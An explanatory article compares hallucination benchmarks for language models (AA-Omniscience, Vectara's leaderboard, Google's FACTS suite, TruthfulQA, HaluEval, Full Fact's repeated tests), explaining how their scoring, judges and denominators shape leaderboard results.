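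The main result is a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions count as zero. The penalty for each wrong answer is effectively 1, so guessing raises the expected score when an answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues consider this score better than plain accuracy but too lenient for some uses.

When the first version appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. A later Artificial Analysis page, still using the first version, listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 as the model with the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

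Scores have since risen sharply, even though the questions are harder. These are the leaders on version 1.1 as of late 2026.

| Measure | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 67 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% |
| Hallucination rate, of questions not answered correctly | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | 4% |

Subtracting Claude's net score from its accuracy (79 − 67) gives about 12% of all questions answered wrongly. That is about 13% of the questions it attempted, but about 57% of those it did not answer correctly. So although Claude had the best net score, it guessed wrongly more often than it abstained.

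Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time", measured as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly. The same article puts it among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions (4.2% of the remaining 55%).

Which of the two is more reliable depends on the penalty for an error. Claude is ahead at the benchmark's penalty of 1, but at a penalty of 9 it would score about −29, while Gemini would score at least 24. The prompt didn't state a penalty of 9, however, and the models might have behaved differently if it had.

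LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, but it is a very small model and presumably declines most of the questions. Anyone sorting the leaderboard by hallucination rate should also look at accuracy.

Models do not seem to be scoring higher because they have partly memorised the test questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the scores on public and private questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points.

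The benchmark also counts towards the company's overall ranking of models, which partly answers the complaint that leaderboards ignore hallucination. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the overall score, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. Because of the hallucination rate's unusual denominator, a model can learn an answer without raising its overall score. If the first invented model learned one of the six answers it had declined to give, it would gain 0.1 points for accuracy and lose 0.1 for its higher hallucination rate.

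## Choosing a benchmark and reading its leaderboard

Someone choosing a model needs a benchmark whose task resembles their own. AA-Omniscience, for example, tests factual recall, so it is a poor guide to which model will summarise a report most faithfully. The software company Vectara publishes the best-known ranking for summaries. Google's FACTS suite, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), has separate tests for answering from a document, from memory and with web search. The table compares these with other well-known benchmarks.

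| Benchmark | Task | Standard of truth | Unit | Judge | Denominator | Does it still separate models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's leaderboard | Summarise a document | The document | Whole summary | HHEM, a small trained checker | Summaries written, without refusals | Yes, at its relaunch in late 2025 |
| FACTS Grounding | Write a long answer from a document | The document | Whole response | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | All responses | Barely, among the leaders |
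| FACTS Parametric | Answer a short question from memory | Reference answer supported by Wikipedia | Answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All questions | Yes |
| SimpleQA Verified | Answer a short question from memory | Reference answer | Answer | A judge model | All questions and attempts, combined | Probably, if models cannot search |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer a short question from memory | Reference answer | Answer | A judge model | All questions, or those not answered correctly | Yes |
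| HalluLens, short answers | Answer a new question based on Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Answer | Llama 3.1 70B | Attempted answers | It did for the older models it tested |
| TruthfulQA | Answer a question that invites a misconception | Reference answers | Answer | A judge model, or multiple choice | All questions | No |
| HaluEval | Recognise a hallucinated text | A label on each example | Answer, reply or summary | Comparison with the label | All examples | Poorly, because length gives many labels away |

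Rates from different rows are not comparable, even when the tasks look alike. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries on Vectara's leaderboard and failed 31% of the time on FACTS Grounding. Both tests check its output against a document, but they use different documents, requests and judges. FACTS also counts unhelpful answers as failures.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara gives every model the same articles and the same prompt. The prompt asks for a concise summary, forbids inference and outside knowledge, and limits the summary to 20% of the article's length.

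1. The model summarises each article, or replies with a set sentence if it cannot.
2. HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, compares the summary with the article and returns a score between 0 and 1.
3. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
4. The hallucination rate is the share of written summaries that score below 0.5. The leaderboard lists the answer rate and the average summary length separately.

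Leaving out refusals can make a model that declines difficult articles look better than it is. Suppose a model summarises 95% of the articles and hallucinates in 5% of those summaries. If it would have hallucinated in every summary it declined to write, its rate over the whole set would be 9.75%. Vectara included only models with an answer rate of at least 95% in its main chart, which limits this effect but does not remove it.

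#### The harder articles

The first version of the leaderboard, from 2023, used about a thousand documents, including CNN and Daily Mail news stories (Vectara, *Cut the bull detecting hallucinations in large language models*). *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports a median length of 217 words, with a quarter of the articles at 42 words or fewer. Texts that short are easy to summarise, and by 2025 many models had similar scores near the top.

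With a thousand articles, small differences between those models meant little. GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5% and o1 had 2.4%. If the two sets of summaries are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error on that 0.9-point difference is about 1.2 percentage points.

In late 2025, Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport. About half are technically complex, such as a manual's description of how a chip starts up. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's May 2026 summary of the project, gives their length as 50 to 24,000 words and the detector as HHEM-2.3. The earlier leaderboard used HHEM-2.1.

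Hallucination rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate in the new ranking at 3.3%, and the rates for models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM were not much higher. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro did not make the top 25. Rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones and tended to rise with article length.

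The articles, the prompt and the detector had all changed, so the increase doesn't mean that models had got worse, and rates from the old leaderboard can only be compared with each other. The larger set makes the new rates more precise. The sampling margin on a rate of 3.3% is about 0.4 percentage points with 7,700 articles, compared with 1.1 with 1,000. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the launch ranking, so anyone choosing a model now should look up its current entry.

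#### How accurate the detector is

A sampling margin doesn't include the detector's mistakes. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, tested HHEM-2.1-Open on four sets of human-labelled summaries. Its balanced accuracy averaged 65.8% when it scored whole summaries. The best method in the same test, GPT-4o with a suitable prompt, averaged 77.4%. HHEM did well for a model with only 110 million parameters, but it still made many mistakes.

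*FaithBench* also compared the leaderboard's ranking of ten models with a ranking based on its own human labels. The two rankings disagreed about which model was better in 16 of the 45 pairs, whereas a random ranking would disagree in about 22. Some disagreement was inevitable, because *FaithBench* is a small set of deliberately hard cases. Even so, a difference of one or two places on the old leaderboard was weak evidence that one model was more faithful than another.

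A judge model came closer to the human ranking when its prompt showed how people had labelled other summaries of the same article. Tamber and colleagues propose this method, called FaithJudge. With o3-mini as the judge, only six pairs were in a different order from the human ranking, and balanced accuracy on *FaithBench* was 84.0%. The same model reached at most 68.8% without those examples. The drawback is that people must first label several summaries of every test article.

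For models near the top of Vectara's ranking, missed hallucinations are a bigger concern than false alarms. If HHEM flags 3.3% of a model's summaries, at most 3.3% can be false alarms, but it could have missed hallucinations in any number of the other 96.7%.

### Why reasoning models score worse

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. On Vectara's original articles, each of the four that the company compared had a higher rate than a similar model without this step. The figures are from Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*

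| Model without reasoning | Model with reasoning | Rate without | Rate with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 3.0% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | o1 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.3% | 1.8% |

The gaps for the OpenAI and Google models could be due to chance. Those for DeepSeek and Qwen are too large for that.

The reasoning steps do not seem to be the cause. When Vectara added R1's reasoning to V3's prompt, V3's rate fell from 3.9% to 3.3%. When it told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%. The training that produced R1 may have changed how it writes, but these tests could not detect that because V3 wrote the summaries in both.

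#### Helpful additions

R1 often added true background. One article named the hosts of a programme called *Weekly Idol*, and R1 described the programme as a South Korean television show. In another case, R1 changed "plants" found in a grow house to "cannabis". Five people reviewed 50 pairs of summaries in which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and accepted the other's.

| Summaries out of 50 | R1 | V3 |
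|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 46 | 19 |
| Benign additions | 33 | 7 |
| Other hallucinations | 13 | 12 |

Without the benign additions, the two models did about equally badly. The sample includes only pairs on which HHEM's verdicts differed, so it can't give the models' overall rates. It does suggest that much of R1's high rate came from additions that many readers would accept. Those additions still broke the instruction to use only the article, so it is reasonable for this leaderboard to count them.

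#### Detector error

HHEM may also have made the gap look wider by missing too many of V3's hallucinations. Its labels matched the reviewers' on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's. Since it flagged exactly one summary in each pair, those percentages imply that it missed at least 12 of V3's 19 hallucinated summaries.

Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* also scored the summaries with pairs of other judge models, using the method from the first version of FACTS Grounding, and found a much smaller gap.

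| Judge | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

R1's hallucination rate was 3.7 times V3's according to HHEM but only about 1.5 times according to the judge models. For the OpenAI models, the order reversed, with the reasoning model doing better. The judge models appear to flag benign additions less often than HHEM does. With a similar prompt, a judge model agreed with the reviewers on only 17% of R1's summaries, most of which contained such an addition. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning makes models less faithful.

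#### Summary length

A longer summary has more chances to include an error, and one error can be enough for the whole summary to fail. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with five claims has about a 5% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and a summary with 15 claims has about a 14% chance. Summary lengths can vary widely between models because the prompt's limit is 20% of the article's length, which is 4,800 words for a 24,000-word article. It is worth comparing two models' average summary lengths on the leaderboard before concluding that one is less faithful than the other.

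Reasoning models don't hallucinate more on every benchmark. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* found that reasoning models such as Qwen 3 and Claude 4 Opus in its thinking mode avoided hallucinations better than general-purpose models. The report tested for factual errors as well as faithfulness, and reasoning may help more with facts. The safest reading of Vectara's results is that several reasoning models do worse at short, strictly faithful summaries, and that the causes differ from model to model.

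### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding uses a wider range of requests than Vectara's leaderboard. Its requests include questions, summaries and rewriting. One is for the outcomes of a French study of pregnancy in women over 40. People wrote the prompts, and each combines a request with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document.

Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each pass a response only if every claim in it is supported by the prompt or needs no support. The unadjusted score is the average of the two judges' pass rates. If one judge passes 72% of a model's responses and the other passes 66%, the model's unadjusted score is 69%.

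The same judges then look for responses that avoid the question. A model asked why a company's revenue fell might reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports this reply, but the reply doesn't explain the fall. Cheng and colleagues count such responses as inaccurate, so a model can't get a high score by writing very little. The final score combines two faults, so a low score alone doesn't show whether a model invents things or avoids questions.

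Averaging scores from two companies' judges should reduce the effect of any bias towards a judge's own model family. But models from Google and OpenAI are still scored by a judge from their own company, unlike models from Anthropic or xAI. The first version of the benchmark also had a Claude judge. It is unclear how much sharing a company with a judge matters. When Tamber and colleagues looked for such bias in FaithJudge, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked o3-mini above itself, while the other two judges ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first.

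#### A ceiling set by the judges

Cheng and colleagues tested the judges on 320 human-labelled responses. The published precision and recall imply these counts.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded responses it passed | 210 of 252 | 183 of 252 |
| Ungrounded responses it caught | 33 of 68 | 46 of 68 |
| Accuracy | 75.9% | 71.6% |

Cheng and colleagues chose the two judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy because a judge that passed everything would have been right 78.8% of the time, more often than either of them.

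If these error rates were the same for every model, a model whose responses were all grounded and helpful would score only about 78%. A model with no grounded responses would still score about 42% before deductions for unhelpful responses. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, so either the judges are stricter with some models or o3 lost many points for unhelpfulness.

The best scores are already close to 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro led in December 2025 with 74.2%, and by March 2026 GPT-5.2 had reached 76.2%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. Judge errors may therefore account for much of the remaining room for improvement. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 69.0% and 69.9% in December, each with a margin of error of 2.1 points, so these scores don't establish which of the three is better.

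### The rest of the FACTS suite

Google DeepMind (2025) launched the full suite with Kaggle, a data science platform that runs the tests and keeps some of the questions private. The headline FACTS Score is the average accuracy across four tests: Grounding, one with questions about images, and two with short answers.

FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory, such as who played the harmonica in the theme of *The Rockford Files*. The team started with questions that interest many users, favoured less common topics, and kept only those that five open-weight models all got wrong. Three people then checked each answer. Because of that filter, a model that scores 30% would probably do much better on ordinary questions.

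FACTS Search gives every model the same search engine and 1,884 questions, most of which take several steps to answer. One requires the model to find the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*.

The table shows some of the December 2025 results. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of right answers and questions the model declined.

| Model | Grounding | Parametric: right | Parametric: wrong | Parametric: declined | Search |
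|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 76% | 22% | 1% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 63% | 35% | 2% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 56% | 31% | 13% | 78% |
| o3 | 36% | 57% | 41% | 2% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 31% | 64% | 5% | 60% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58% | 16% | 16% | 68% | 68% |

#### One model, two very different rates

Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro when it had a document, but it gave wrong answers to 64% of the questions it had to answer from memory. When the facts are in the prompt, a model only has to use them accurately and add nothing. To answer from memory, it needs to have learned the fact in training, and smaller models generally retain fewer obscure facts. It also has to decline when it lacks the fact, and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined only 5% of the questions.

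Gemini 2.5 Flash could have been a reasonable choice over a larger and more expensive model for summarising contracts, but not for answering questions about obscure musicians without a search tool. By contrast, o3 was more accurate than GPT-5 from memory but scored far lower on documents.

The FACTS Score hides these differences by averaging them. It also uses plain accuracy for the memory questions, so it gives no credit for abstaining. GPT-5 mini had the lowest accuracy in the table but also the fewest wrong answers, fewer even than Gemini 3 Pro. A reader who cares mainly about avoiding false statements should use the separate results instead of the headline score.

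### How tests wear out

TruthfulQA, released in 2021, has 817 questions on topics that people often have misconceptions about, such as what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds. In the original study, the best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The questions and answers have been public ever since and have leaked into training data, so a newer model's high score may come from having seen the answers and is not evidence that it resists misconceptions in general.

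Some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are also wrong, which makes leaked questions a more serious problem. If 5% of a test's references are wrong, a model that knows the truth about everything would score 95%, while one that had memorised the references would score 100%. Near the top of such a ranking, a higher score could reflect memorisation rather than accuracy.

*HaluEval* (2023) measures how well a model recognises hallucinations, not how often it produces them, so a good score is no evidence that the model's own answers are reliable. The model under test reads a text and says whether it is hallucinated. For most examples, ChatGPT wrote a deliberately hallucinated answer, dialogue reply or summary to go with a correct one. The length of these hallucinated texts can help a model identify them, and errors that an old model wrote on request may differ from those that current models make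 by accident.

Benchmark developers have tried several ways to keep their tests useful. Vectara keeps its articles private and Kaggle holds back part of FACTS, while *HalluLens* generates new questions for each evaluation and Artificial Analysis removes questions that have become too easy. But outsiders can't find wrong reference answers in a private test, and scores from before and after the questions change are not comparable. Keeping some questions public and some private, as FACTS does, is a good compromise because a model that does much better on the public ones has probably seen them.

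### Answers that change from one day to the next

Most leaderboards test each model once, but a user who asks the same question twice may get two different answers. To measure this, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026). Fact-checkers assessed the answers to 22 of the questions by hand, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

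Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* uses five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility. Consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is worded differently. Civic responsibility includes giving balanced information on democratic questions.

Full Fact found that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule that applies in one part of the UK as though it applied everywhere. Full Fact also found a few clear inconsistencies. With only 22 questions, all assessed for a British audience, the study is more useful for identifying kinds of error than for estimating how common they are.

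Repeated testing can reveal a difference between models that a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Suppose one model always gets the same 80% of questions right and the rest wrong, while another has an 80% chance of getting each question right on any given day. Both average 80%, but asking again will often expose the second model's mistakes and will never correct the first's. A chatbot's answers can change for several reasons, including random sampling, new search results and updates to the chatbot, so testing it may not give the same results as testing the underlying model.

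### What developers measure themselves

Developers also report hallucination rates in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 reports results on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, graded by a judge model with web access. With browsing, the share of claims containing an error was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning version than for o3, and the share of responses with at least one major error was 78% lower. Both figures describe the same improvement, but the second sounds larger because it counts responses instead of claims and ignores minor errors.

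A developer's own tests can be closer to everyday use than a set of obscure trivia questions. But each developer chooses its own prompts and judge, so its figures are mainly useful for comparing its own models. Anyone comparing model cards from two companies should check whether the models could search, whether the rate is per claim or per response, and how abstentions were counted.

*HalluHard*, a 2026 benchmark, tests multi-turn conversations, in which a model can build on its own earlier mistakes. Its rates are therefore not comparable with those from the single-turn tests in the table.
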